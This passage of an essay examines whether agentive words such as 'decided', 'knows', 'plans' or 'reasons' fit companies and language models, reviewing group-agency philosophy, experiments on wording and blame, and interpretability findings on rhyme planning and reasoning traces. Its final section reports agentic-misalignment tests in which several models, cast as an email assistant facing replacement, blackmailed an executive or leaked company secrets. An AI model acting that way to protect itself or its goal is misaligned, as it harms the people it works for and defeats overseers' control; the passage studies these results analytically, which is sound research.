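In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit defend the idea that companies can make decisions. On their account, an agent represents how things are, has goals, and acts on both. They argue that an organised group can meet this description, and that its views can differ from those of most of its members. Suppose three directors agree to dismiss some staff only if software can do the work and the savings would exceed the cost of the layoffs.

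| | Can software do the work? | Would the savings exceed the cost? | Dismiss the staff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on the two conditions and follows the result, it dismisses the staff, although two of the three directors oppose this. If it votes on the dismissals directly, it keeps the staff while holding that both conditions for dismissing them are met. To be consistent, a board must sometimes adopt a view that most directors reject. List and Pettit conclude that nobody can work out a group's views by counting its members' views on the same question, so it makes sense to treat the group as an agent in its own right. They add that the group should be held responsible, because otherwise it could do serious harm for which each member has a good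 excuse.

Individualists reply that only people act. The sociologist Max Weber held that organisations are only the organised actions of individual people. The philosopher Kirk Ludwig analyses sentences such as "the company decided" as claims about people acting in roles that others accept. In the example, three directors voted and somebody had adopted a rule for combining their votes. On this view, a description of the votes and the rule covers everything the board did.

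List and Pettit don't believe that a board has an extra mind, so the two sides can agree on everything that happened at the meeting. The individualist description is more useful for finding out who could have changed the result, but it has to include the voting rule, because a reader who knew only the directors' opinions would expect the staff to keep their jobs.

But List and Pettit's definition of an agent doesn't help critics who want to keep "decide" for people and companies. The definition depends on how a thing works rather than what it is made of, and their first example is a small robot that sets fallen cylinders upright. The better reason for treating companies differently is that they can be held responsible for what happens. Unlike the robot, a company can own money, pay damages, and change its rules when its directors lose a case.

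A restatement can name just the company if the question is who should pay. Air Canada had to compensate Jake Moffatt although the tribunal never identified the employee who set up the chatbot. But the writer has to name particular people if the question is who could have acted differently. At Block, that means Dorsey. For the missing junior jobs, it means thousands of managers who each left a few posts unfilled, and payroll records can't show why they did.

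## Whether the wording changes what readers think

Critics of agentive claims usually argue that the wording does harm. They expect people who read that a program "thinks" or "decided" to overestimate it and to put too little blame on the company behind it. Both are predictions about readers, so researchers can test them by giving two groups differently worded versions of a text and comparing their answers.

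### Credit and blame for a single event

Earlier experiments had found such effects in sentences about people. The psychologists Caitlin Fausey and Lera Boroditsky asked participants to judge a woman who reached for a napkin and set a tablecloth on fire. Those who read that she "toppled the candle" blamed her more, and thought she should pay more, than those who read that "the candle toppled".

In October 2018, Christie's sold a portrait called *Edmond de Belamy* for $432,500, more than forty times its estimate, after advertising it as "not the product of a human mind". Obvious, an art collective in Paris, had selected, printed and marketed the image. Obvious had apparently adapted code that Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old artist, had put online, and it kept all the money.

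Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, gave about 320 people a story based on this sale. One version described the system as a tool that a human artist used, and the other as an artist in its own right. Readers rated how responsible each party was for the outcome, which was either a prestigious sale or a fine for breach of copyright, and divided the money or the fine among the humans. Readers of the second version held the AI more responsible (*p* = 0.007, where *p* is the chance of a difference at least this large if the wording had no effect). They held the artist less responsible (*p* = 0.027), and the technologist who had written the learning algorithm more responsible (*p* = 0.005). Their division of the money followed the same pattern.

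This supports only half of what the critics predict. The agentive version moved responsibility away from the person who used the machine and towards the machine itself, but the person who built it got more credit and more blame. A software company in the technologist's position would have had no reason to prefer that version when there was a fine to pay. The two versions also differed in content as well as style, since somebody who reads that the AI is the artist can reasonably infer that the human did less of the work.

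*Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* tests the prediction about companies more directly. Petersen and Almor wrote a story in which a language model called "Dr. A.I." gave dangerous health advice that put many patients in hospital. In one version the AI was the subject of the active verbs, and in the other it was described as an instrument. The 122 students in the final sample rated the responsibility of the AI, the company and the patients from 1 to 100, and also rated their own experience with AI.

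Across both versions, blame averaged 70 for the company, 49 for the AI and 43 for the patients, and the averages did not differ between the versions. Averages describe these ratings poorly because many students gave the AI 0, 50 or 100, so Petersen and Almor used a statistical model based on the order of the ratings. In this model, the agent version increased blame for the AI only among students with little experience of AI (*p* = 0.032 for the interaction between wording and experience). The model also estimated somewhat less blame for the company in the agent version (*p* = 0.036).

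Petersen and Almor conclude that experience protects people from the effects of agentive wording. The ratings of the AI fit this conclusion, but the wording affected ratings of the company more among the more experienced students. A critic who worries that such wording lets companies escape blame would therefore have more reason to worry about experienced readers than inexperienced ones.

These results are too fragile to support a general claim about readers. Petersen and Almor tested three parties, and the usual correction for that divides the conventional threshold of 0.05 by three, giving 0.017. Of the wording effects, only the interaction for the company (*p* = 0.015) is below that. They also compared several statistical models before choosing one, and had not fixed the sample size in advance. Half the students rated their own experience at 10 or less, so the model was based on few experienced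 readers.

The study could also have missed a real effect. Petersen and Almor excluded 35 of the 157 students recruited, some for not finishing and others for being unable to retell the story. One rejected retelling described "an online Dr." who handed out medication. If the agent version led more students to take Dr. A.I. for a human doctor, the exclusions removed the students it had misled most.

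### Trust in products and opinions about AI

Emily Bender and Nanna Inie, who recommend rewording agentive claims, also helped test whether human wording makes people trust a product more. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) invented eight pairs of products, such as two drone systems and two legal advisers, and described each product in fewer than 80 words. In every pair, one description used human or biological wording and the other avoided it, and the researchers randomly varied which product got which description. Each of the 954 participants said which product they would trust more for themselves, which they thought would give its users better output, or both.

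People chose the product with human wording 51.0 per cent of the time when asked about personal trust (2,544 of 4,985 choices) and 50.9 per cent of the time when asked about trust in its output. Neither figure differs significantly from an even split. If the choices were independent, the true figure for personal trust probably lies between 49.6 and 52.4 per cent, so any overall effect is likely to be small.

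Wording may still matter for particular products. In the first of two studies, participants preferred human wording for recommendation programs and personal assistants, and plain wording for drones. Inie and colleagues then repeated the study with new participants and swapped the kinds of human wording between products, for example describing the assistants as acting rather than thinking. Only the preference for the assistants was significant again. Across the two studies there are 32 comparisons between wordings (eight pairs, two questions, two studies). Five were significant, and one or two would be expected by chance. Many participants also explained that they trusted neither product and had picked the less dangerous one, so their choices do not show that they would rely on the product they picked.

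Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test of whether wording changes opinions, in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*. They recruited Americans with no background in computing and kept the 815 who passed a reading test. Most read seven to eight pages of published articles about language models or recommendation systems, which the researchers had edited into two versions. In one version, nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while in the other, nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

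Participants answered questions before and after reading. They ranked the user, the developer and the AI by responsibility for harm in short scenarios, and gave opinions on loss of human control, the replacement of workers, safety testing, and whether AI is good for society. Hou and colleagues measured the effect of the wording on each answer as

effect = (after − before, human wording) − (after − before, plain wording)

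Subtracting the earlier answers matters because the groups started with different averages. On a five-point scale for AI's effect on society, readers of the plain articles about language models began at 1.84 and readers of the human-worded ones at 2.20. Both groups then rose by 0.13, so the wording had no effect. For recommendation systems, the average rose by 0.05 among readers of the plain articles and 0.10 among readers of the human-worded ones. In the responsibility rankings, with both technologies combined, the wording changed each party's average by at most about 0.02 of a place.

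A result that is not significant can mean either that there is no effect or that the experiment was too small to find one. To tell these apart, Hou and colleagues calculated a Bayes factor, which is a ratio of the same kind as the one for Grok's apology:

*BF*₀₁ = *P*(data | the wording has no effect) / *P*(data | the wording has an effect)

A value above 3 counts as moderate evidence of no effect, and above 10 as strong evidence. With the technologies combined, the values for 12 of the 13 measures were between 3.8 and 9.2. The value for the developer's responsibility was 6.4, so someone who started with even odds should now be about 86 per cent confident that the wording doesn't affect that measure. The remaining measure, whether AI will match human teachers, was inconclusive.

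The ratio's denominator depends on how large an effect one expects. Hou and colleagues assumed that effects would typically be about one-eighth of the scale's width, or half a point on a five-point scale. On that assumption, 17 of the 26 comparisons within a single technology favoured no effect. When they halved the assumed size, only 5 did. The experiment is therefore good evidence against large effects of wording but much weaker evidence against small ones, which could still matter if a text reaches millions of people.

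Opinions can change in one sitting, as they did among another 97 participants who read three texts about catastrophic risks from AI. Their rating of AI's effect on society fell by 0.40 and their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32, with very strong evidence for both changes. Both ratings rose in every other group, so the difference between this group and the others was about half a point.

The warnings probably also increased fear of losing control, although the analysis by Hou and colleagues was inconclusive on this. They asked different questions about control before and after the articles, and scores fell in every group, but by only 0.14 after the warnings, compared with 0.29 to 0.75 after the other articles.

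Hou and colleagues did not change the wording of the warnings, and texts about AI seeking power contain many agentive claims. Readers may have reacted to the events, the verbs or both, so we can't conclude that only content matters.

### Different readers, words and questions

The results may differ mainly because the researchers asked about different things. The students judged the company in the story they had just read. Hou's participants judged cases unrelated to the articles, such as a restaurant whose chatbot gave a customer the wrong opening hours. The two findings are compatible, because a headline could make readers blame one company less for one accident without changing their view of developers in general. A company facing a lawsuit would care more about the students' result.

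The length of the texts may also matter. In a short story about an accident, the grammar is one of the few clues to who did what. Several pages of explanation give readers other information to go on, but they also use the wording many more times, so it isn't obvious which text should have the larger effect.

Experience could explain part of the difference too. About 89 per cent of Hou's participants had used a chatbot, whereas Epstein and colleagues published their experiment two years before ChatGPT came out. Research on robots also suggests this. Petersen and Almor recount that factory workers saw a robot as more human when they read that "Paul waits patiently" during lunch than when they read that someone switches "UR-5" to idle mode. The same research team did not find this with technology students. However, the two studies used somewhat different methods, so experience may not be the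 reason.

Hou and colleagues also edited the two sets of articles differently. In the articles about language models, they mostly replaced one description of the machine with another. For example, "behave in ways" became "exhibit patterns", which doesn't mention a person. Their edits to the articles about recommendation systems came closer to a full restatement. "They power your everyday experiences" became a sentence about companies using the systems to influence what people buy. Even so, the comparison for recommendation systems favoured no effect on the developer's perceived responsibility, with a Bayes factor of 3.6.

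All these experimenters tried to keep the facts the same in both versions so that they could attribute any difference to the wording. But a careful restatement also adds facts. The one for "the agent went rogue" at PocketOS includes the exposed token and the missing confirmation step. Readers may well change their minds when they learn these facts, but the experiments provide no evidence either way. If the added facts are what change readers' minds, a writer who only replaces "decided" with "produced an output" should expect little change in whom readers blame.

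### How much of this wording people meet

One reading session may be too short to show an effect that builds up over years. The size of such an effect could depend partly on how often people meet the wording. *Iowa State University researchers dive into language that humanizes AI systems* (Draisey, 2026) describes a study in which Jo Mackiewicz, Jeanine Aune and two colleagues searched more than 20 billion words of news from 20 countries for "AI" or "ChatGPT" with a mental verb, such as "learns", "means", "understands" or "knows".

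Such pairs were uncommon, though the researchers had expected to find them everywhere, and many were harmless in context. "AI needs a lot of data", for instance, no more implies a mind than "the car needs petrol" does. Mackiewicz argues that strict lists of forbidden words are flawed for this reason, and that writers should think about how their readers will take a phrase. Aune still prefers to say that a program outputs text, and reports that some students now call ChatGPT "he".

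The search looked for mental verbs, so it would have missed agentive claims without them, such as "AI is taking jobs" and "an AI agent deleted the database". News is also more carefully edited than most writing, and journalists often follow a style guide such as the Associated Press's. Social media, which the Iowa State team has not studied, probably contains more wording that makes AI sound human.

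Chatbots also produce such wording about themselves. *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) sorts it into 19 types, using 395 exchanges from news reports, research papers and social media. One type suggests that the system can be hurt, as in the output "Please don't hate me" from Microsoft's Bing Chat. DeVrio and colleagues chose exchanges that somebody had called human-like or harmful, so their sample can't show how common such output is. They also did not test its effect on users.

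However, a newspaper can achieve only a limited amount by changing its own wording. A person who uses a chatbot every day reads far more sentences beginning "I think" or "I'm sorry" than articles about how chatbots work. Most of Hou's participants had already seen such output, whichever version of the articles they got. Replacing "the model answers" with "the model outputs an answer" removes a small part of the human wording these readers see, and only the developers can change the rest.

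### Wrong beliefs and false sentences

A true sentence can mislead readers. "Scan AI saved many lives", for example, can be correct and still make readers underrate the doctors. It is also possible for a sentence to be false without misleading anyone. If somebody says that a printer hates her, her colleagues don't look for a motive. So evidence that the phrase "how they think" doesn't change what readers believe about language models isn't evidence that the models think. Likewise, proving that they don't think wouldn't show that the phrase had misled anyone.

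Most of the experiments don't measure whether readers' beliefs are wrong. They ask for ratings of blame, trust or hope, and nobody knows how much blame out of 100 Dr. A.I. deserved. If there is a right rating, and two groups who read the same facts give different ratings, at least one group is wrong, but we can't tell which from the ratings.

A better test would use questions with correct answers. It could use the two descriptions of the number-drawing program that Brooker and colleagues discuss. Half the participants could read that the program "learns", and the other half that it checks a list. The experimenter would then ask whether repeats become rarer or more common as the program runs, and count the wrong answers in each group.

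Hou and colleagues did include questions with right answers in their reading test, but used the scores only to decide whose responses to keep. They excluded 38 of the 200 people given the plain articles about language models and 25 of the 200 given the human-worded ones. Chance could explain the difference (*p* is about 0.07). If the difference is real, the plain version was harder to follow, a drawback to weigh against any benefits of restating.

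## "The model knows": describing what a language model does

The experiments on wording mostly tested people from outside the field. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, worried more about the researchers. A programmer who names the main loop of his program UNDERSTAND assumes what he ought to show, and he may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". McDermott's advice, reproduced in *Wishful mnemonics* (2023), was to call the loop G0034 and see whether the programmer could still convince anyone that it did some part of understanding.

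A computer runs the loop the same way under either name, so the name isn't evidence of anything. After renaming it, a programmer who claims that the program understands has to point to something the loop does. But renaming the loop doesn't show that the program lacks understanding.

ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s, is a good program to try this on. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), Weizenbaum meant it as a platform for research on conversation between people and machines, though people remember it as the first chatbot. In its best-known form, it replies like a psychotherapist. It looks for keywords in the user's sentence, splits the sentence around them, and puts some of the pieces into a template. If the user types "It seems that you hate me", the program finds "you" and "me", takes the text between them, and prints "What makes you think I hate you?"

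This rule copies the text between two pronouns. That is easier to see if the rule is called G0034 than if it is called DISCUSS-HOSTILITY, a name a programmer might have chosen. The rule copies even a made-up word, answering "It seems that you blick me" with "What makes you think I blick you?" A therapist might give the same reply to a word she had misheard, but unlike the rule, she would respond differently to hatred and to admiration.

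Weizenbaum (1967), in *Contextual understanding by computers*, thought that ELIZA's users themselves supplied the knowledge and insight they attributed to it, which he called "the speaker's contribution to the conversation". Harry Collins later said much the same about people who use calculators. Weizenbaum's original paper, *ELIZA*, refers to the saying that to explain is to explain away. That is true of ELIZA, because nothing in its rules corresponds to understanding a complaint. Whether it is true of a language model depends on what we find when we explain how the model works.

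### Who first walked on the Moon

In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, argues that a factual question to a language model is really a question about which words are likely to come next. A user who enters "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and gets "Neil Armstrong" has asked which words are most likely to follow that sequence, given how words are distributed in a vast body of public text. The prompt "Twinkle twinkle" asks the same kind of question, but nobody would say that the model knows a fact because it answers "little star". The model performs the same operation in both cases, and only people treat one output as a fact and the other as a lyric.

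Much of this restatement describes what people do. Journalists and historians wrote that Armstrong was the first person on the moon, a company collected their text and trained a model on it, and a user takes the output as an answer. Guest (2025) argues in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* that all AI depends on human mental work, which the technology often hides.

"The model knows who first walked on the Moon" still predicts the output well, because the easiest way for a person to guess the likely next words is to recall the right answer. The restatement predicts better where knowing a fact differs from having a sentence in the training text. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 about many celebrities and their parents. It answered questions such as "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" correctly 79 per cent of the time, but reversed questions, such as "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's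 son?", only 33 per cent of the time. A person who knows that Pfeiffer is Cruise's mother could normally answer both. The gap probably arose because far more text mentions the celebrity before the parent than the other way round.

Shanahan separates the bare model from the system that people build around it. The bare model only computes probabilities for the next piece of text, and it does nothing until somebody embeds it in a larger program. In his example of a simple chatbot, developers add software that picks words and manages turns, along with hidden text that introduces a conversation between a user and a knowledgeable assistant. He accepts that it makes sense to ask whether the whole system has beliefs, but in 2022 he answered no for a simple chatbot, because he thinks a belief about the world requires the ability to check it against the world and revise it.

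Some readers took Shanahan to mean that language models merely predict words and therefore can't have beliefs. He rejects that reading in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024). He is asking when the word "belief" is appropriate, and offers no theory of what models ultimately are. He thinks the word belongs first of all to situations like walking over to a pot, seeing whether it is full of water and reporting back, which a simple chatbot can't do. He expects the word to need fewer caveats as developers add image input, web searches, the ability to run code, and finally a body. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024), which he wrote with Beth Singler, says that current models are surely more than "stochastic parrots", a phrase Emily Bender and colleagues used for programs that stitch together bits of language without regard to meaning.

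By Shanahan's standard, the coding agents of 2026 come closer to having beliefs than the chatbots of 2022 did. An agent that runs a test, receives an error and rewrites the file has checked something outside the conversation. So "It knows the test fails" may be a fair description of the agent, even if it is a poor description of the model alone.

### Arithmetic, words and features

Shanahan's restatement describes what a model produces, but little of how the model produces it. A writer can describe the mechanism at several levels, just as one can describe a calculator by its voltages or by its shifting and adding.

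At the lowest level, a language model does arithmetic. It turns each piece of text into a list of numbers, then multiplies and adds them in a series of layers, using the weights that developers adjusted in training. The numbers it produces along the way are its activations. It ends with a score *z* for each possible next piece of text, and converts the scores into probabilities:

*P*(*w*) = exp(*z*(*w*)) / Σ exp(*z*(*v*))

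Here *w* is one possible next piece, and the sum runs over every possible piece *v*. If the only candidates were "rabbit", "habit" and "horse", with scores of 5, 4 and 1, their probabilities would be about 72, 27 and 1 per cent.

Somebody with the weights and enough time could reproduce these probabilities for any prompt, but the list of multiplications wouldn't help her guess the next line of a poem. Shanahan's description, next-word prediction, is at a higher level and covers the whole calculation from prompt to probabilities. Between these two levels, researchers look for features, which are patterns in the activations that stand for something. A feature stands for rabbits if it is active on text about rabbits and the later layers use it to make words about rabbits more likely.

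All of these descriptions can be true of the same model. It is a mistake to use a true statement at one level to deny something at another. "It only predicts the next word, so it can't plan" is no better an argument than "the calculator only switches voltages, so it can't multiply". *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) similarly treats inferring "no understanding" from next-word prediction as the mirror image of inferring a human-like mind from fluent conversation.

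### A rhyme chosen before the line

Anthropic's researchers had expected to find no planning when they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, writes rhyming verse. Anthropic reports that they guessed the model wrote word by word, without much forethought, until it reached the end of the line and had to find a rhyme. In their example, the first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

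Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested this guess in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They trained a second network to reproduce the model's internal calculations, using units that are each active on only a few kinds of text. They labelled each unit by examining the texts that activated it and the words it made more likely. Units labelled "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had produced any of the second line.

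McDermott could have objected to the label "rabbit" as he did to UNDERSTAND. The researchers chose the label, and the unit might have responded to something else, such as the sound of the rhyme. But they could have called the unit F0034 and still observed what it did. When they suppressed it at the line break, the model produced "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they instead added a feature for "green", the model produced a line that ended in "green", which made sense but no longer rhymed.

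To make such a change, researchers replace the list of activations *x* with *x* + *αd*, where *d* is the feature's pattern and *α* sets how much of it to add or, if negative, to remove. The rest of the calculation runs as usual. In the example with three candidates, lowering the score for "rabbit" from 5 to 2 would raise the probability of "habit" from 27 to 84 per cent.

The feature affected the words before the last one as well as the last word itself. "Like a starving" leads naturally to an animal, and "a powerful" leads to a habit. A bias towards "rabbit" that only showed up when a noun was due would not explain the change in the earlier words.

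The second network is only an approximation, and Lindsey and colleagues said they got satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. But *What's the Plan?* reports similar results for many models with much simpler techniques. The researchers could change which rhyme a model produced, or which answer it gave to a question, by altering its activations.

"Claude planned its rhyme" can now be restated without mentioning intention. Anthropic trained a network on human text, including verse, and a user supplied a first line. At the line break, the network's activations contained patterns for words that rhyme with "grab it", and these patterns influenced the words that followed. The restatement still includes a state that represents an outcome before it occurs and shapes the steps towards it, which is much of what people mean by a plan.

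When scientists explain something, they sometimes keep the old word and sometimes drop it. Physicists kept "temperature" after they traced it to the motion of molecules, because that motion accounts for thermometer readings. Chemists dropped "phlogiston", a substance that burning things supposedly released, because nothing in their explanation of burning corresponded to it. ELIZA's "understanding" is like phlogiston, but Claude's "plan" is more like temperature, so we can keep the word and use the mechanical description to say what it refers to.

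"Plan" has a narrow meaning here, though. A person who plans a verse can explain why she chose the ending, give it up if an editor objects, and care whether the poem is any good. The rhyme experiment tested none of this. It also didn't test whether the model has goals that last beyond a line of verse, which requires other measures. A writer who keeps "plan" should say what it covers, for instance that features for the line's last word were active in the model before it produced the first word.

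### Concepts that a model is ready to output

In July 2026 Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic went from features for single words to a whole group of internal patterns, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, identifies which concepts a model's activations are "poised to verbalize", as MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change:

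*J*ᵢⱼ = ∂*y*ᵢ/∂*h*ⱼ

Each entry measures how much an output *y*ᵢ changes when an activation *h*ⱼ changes slightly. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these effects over many contexts, so the lens can show a concept that an activation tends to bring into the output, even if the word for it doesn't appear in this reply. They call the resulting set of patterns the J-space.

*The Model's Inner Stage* (Goltsev, 2026) summarises what Gurnee and colleagues found. The model can produce text that names concepts in the J-space. These concepts also serve as intermediate steps that never appear in its text, and many different later calculations use them. When the researchers removed the J-space, the model could no longer do flexible reasoning but still produced fluent text. Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the global workspace, a theory in neuroscience on which a small part of what the brain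 processes becomes available for report and deliberate thought, while the rest stays automatic.

"J-space" is the kind of name McDermott asked for, since it gives no hint of a mind. "Global workspace" is a claim that needs evidence, and the removal experiment provides some. Nobody could have predicted from the phrase "next-word prediction" that the removal would ruin one ability and spare the other. The experiment doesn't show that the model is conscious, because people disagree about whether this kind of organisation would be enough for consciousness.

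Anthropic studied its own model, so outside scrutiny is important. It invited comments from experts, including Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they explain that they exchanged questions with one of the researchers while the report was still being revised, partly in response to what they asked. This resembles a good review before publication, but having an unconnected team repeat the experiments would provide stronger evidence.

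The finding also affects how much weight to give a chatbot's account of itself. Unlike the xAI review in Grok's apology, a concept in the J-space is inside the model and affects its output, so a reply that mentions the concept may be evidence about the model's state. That evidence is weaker the more often the model would produce the same reply without the concept, and researchers can test this by removing the concept.

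### A neural network made of goats

In *If LLMs Have Human-Like Attributes, Then So Does Age of Empires II* (2026), Adrian de Wynter of Microsoft and the University of York used the strategy game to question how researchers attribute human traits to language models. In the game's map editor, he built a neural network in which a goat on grass counts as 0 and a goat on a bridge counts as 1 (The Decoder, *Microsoft researcher builds a working neural network out of goats*).

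The network has two inputs and two weights, each 0 or 1. One gate outputs 1 if the first input matches the first weight, and another does the same for the second pair. A third gate outputs 1 only if both pairs match. The network is trained to compute "and", which is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. If the weights start at 0 and 1, inputs of 1 and 1 produce 0 instead of 1, because the first pair doesn't match. Another circuit detects the error and returns new weights. Once both weights are 1, the network gives the right output for all four combinations of inputs. The two weights have only four possible settings, so training only selects one of them.

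De Wynter also proves that an idealised version of the game could carry out any computation, including running a language model. 667,000 people in Greater Boston could also run one by texting one another the steps. The replies would be the same as the original model's, but few people would say that Boston felt afraid. De Wynter argues that the impression of human traits depends partly on how the model is presented, such as with quick replies and a familiar chat window, and that researchers should state what they are measuring. He doesn't conclude that language models lack human traits.

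Some readers drew a bolder conclusion. Windows Central's *I read this Age of Empires II essay on human attributes* argues that anyone who thinks language models have morals must admit that the game, given enough time and complexity, is "in the same boat". But the game can run a language model only in the sense that paper can carry a novel. A plan for a rhyme would belong to the model running in the game, and three gates made of goats would not have one, just as a shopping list has no plot.

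In a full copy of Claude 3.5 Haiku built from goats, some of the goats would stand in the pattern for "rabbit" before the second line began, and moving them would change the line. The herd would contain a plan in the narrow sense. A model with 8 billion weights needs roughly 16 billion multiplications and additions for each piece of text. If each took 1,000 gates, and one gate worked every second, the first piece of text would take about 500,000 years. Nobody has any experience of such a herd, and watching a few goats in a maze is poor preparation for judging what that many steps could do, even if a plan made of goats sounds absurd.

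We can't conclude that a system lacks a property just because its parts are simple. People understand English even though no single nerve cell does. If the simplicity of the gates ruled out planning in the herd, the simplicity of nerve cells would count against planning in people. A commenter on Language Log's *Annals of Anthropomorphism* (2026) argued in the other direction that if a program is conscious, it shouldn't matter what executes it or how slowly.

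The philosopher John Searle objected to this kind of reasoning on the grounds that a computer simulation of a storm leaves nobody wet. Consciousness may likewise depend on what a thing is made of, but planning a rhyme is more like multiplication. A simulated calculator that gets 500 for 25 × 20 has given a correct product, and a simulated model that settles on "rabbit" before the line begins has done so as much as the original did.

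De Wynter also argues that if researchers assume a model has a trait, their reasoning is circular when an experiment gives a positive result, and when the result is negative they can't tell whether the assumption or the experiment was at fault. He examined 315 AI papers from mid-2024 to mid-2026 and found that 57 per cent assumed human-like traits. Of the 47 that set out to study such traits, 77 per cent concluded in favour of them. Guest similarly objects that researchers who test AI systems with methods from psychology already assume that the systems are comparable to living things.

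The percentages are a reason for suspicion, but they don't show that the papers are wrong, because researchers can make an assumption and still design a test that might refute it. The rhyme study isn't circular in the way de Wynter describes. The researchers expected to find no planning, and changed their minds after an experiment that could have confirmed that expectation. A negative result can also be informative if the method has already detected the same property in a case where researchers knew it was present.

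De Wynter proposes that researchers report what a system does under stated conditions, without treating the result as evidence for or against a human-like trait. Under this rule, Lindsey and colleagues could report which features were active and how the line changed, but couldn't call it planning. The report would be accurate and easy to test, but it would lose the word "planning", which helped other researchers know what to look for in other models, including models with quite different features.

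### Whether intermediate text is reasoning

Shanahan found "reason" harder to judge than "believe", because a valid inference doesn't depend on its subject matter. If all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred is splonky, whatever the words mean. ELIZA handled "hate" like any other word, which was a defect in a therapist, but nobody can dismiss a model's logic because the model has no experience of the things it reasons about.

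He asks instead what causes each step. A theorem prover is a program that derives each step by the rules of logic, so people can trust its steps. A language model can produce steps that look the same because similar arguments were common in its training text. He thinks the model would deserve full trust only if somebody found a mechanism inside it that follows the rules of logic.

This question became more pressing when companies began using reinforcement learning to train models that produce long chains of thought, and calling that text "reasoning" or "thinking". Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University and colleagues objected to these terms in their 2025 paper *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* They accept that producing the text often improves the answers, but deny that this shows the text is a record of reasoning. They also warn that careful-looking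 steps can give users false confidence in a wrong answer.

Some of their evidence comes from small models that members of the group trained to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a record of the steps a search program had taken, and the solution. The trained models sometimes produced a correct path after invalid steps. The researchers then trained other models on examples in which the record came from a different maze. These models did about as well, and in some cases did better on unfamiliar mazes. The steps for one maze can't be a reason for choosing a path through another, so the text must have helped in some other way.

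Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind in effect gave a partial reply in July 2025. They distinguished text that rationalises an answer the model could have reached without it from text that the model needs in order to compute the answer. If a task is too hard to finish without intermediate steps, the text has to carry results from one step to the next, and a reader can learn from it how the model reached the answer. The maze experiments don't refute this, since they used small models trained for a single kind of task. But they do show that better answers alone don't establish that the text is carrying those results.

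An experimenter can test whether a model uses its written working by altering the text, much as Lindsey and colleagues altered a feature. Suppose that a model multiplies 17 by 24 and writes 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, followed by 408. The experimenter changes 68 to 78 and lets the model continue from there. If the answer becomes 418, the model used the text. If the answer is still 408, the model either reached it by another route or corrected the altered number. Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic ran tests of this kind in 2023 and found that how much the text influenced the answer varied greatly from task to task.

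A model can also combine facts in steps without producing any intermediate text. In another example from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Features for Texas became active before the model produced "Austin", and when the researchers replaced them with features for California, the output became "Sacramento". *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* questions the assumption that models must reason in natural language, and the Dallas example supports the doubt. So Kambhampati and colleagues could be right about the visible text even if the model does reason in its activations. A company that displays such text under the heading "thinking" could help its users by publishing how often changing the text changes the answer.

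## "The model resorted to blackmail": testing rival descriptions by experiment

Claude 3.5 Haiku's plan for a rhyme lasted for one line of verse. The claim that a model has a goal and will harm somebody to protect it is much bigger. The best-known evidence for it comes from tests that Anthropic published in May and June 2025, in which language models wrote emails threatening to expose a man's affair. Many reports said the models had resorted to blackmail to save themselves. Sceptics replied that researchers had written a story and the models had finished it.

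The sceptics' restatement implies something about what the models would have written if the researchers had changed the story. It is therefore a hypothesis and could be false, even though it contains no mental verbs.

### An email assistant about to lose its place

In the test, the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. The company's emails show that Kyle, an executive, is about to replace Alex with another AI system, and that he is having an affair. In *Agentic Misalignment*, the programmer Simon Willison quotes an early description of the test from the Claude 4 system card, the report Anthropic published with the model. According to that description, Claude Opus 4 "will often attempt to blackmail the engineer" responsible for the replacement.

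Anthropic then ran a fuller version on 16 models from several companies. The instructions gave Alex the goal of serving American interests, and the emails showed the company moving away from that goal. Alex also faced replacement. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash produced blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, often misread the set-up. In a version adapted for them, the rates were 9 and 1 per cent.

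None of these figures estimates how often an AI assistant would blackmail somebody in a real office, because that also depends on how often such situations come up:

*P*(blackmail) = Σ *P*(*s*) × *P*(blackmail | *s*)

The sum runs over every situation *s* in which people use the model. The study measured the last factor for a few situations the researchers had built to make blackmail likely. Anthropic acknowledged that the scene left the model few other options, and said it knew of no such case in real use.

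### Predictions for a changed scene

"The model protected itself" and "the model protected its goal" are different claims, and the sceptics' description is a rival to both. Some of the study's variations help distinguish between them.

| Change to the scene | If the model protects itself | If it protects its goal | If it completes a familiar story | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No replacement and no conflict over goals, but Kyle still has an affair | No blackmail | No blackmail | No blackmail, since nobody in the story has a motive | No blackmail |
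| The replacement shares the model's goals | Blackmail | Little blackmail | Blackmail | Blackmail in 84 per cent of Claude Opus 4's runs |
| A conflict over goals, but no replacement, and a chance to leak company secrets | No leak | Leak | Leak | Models still leaked secrets |

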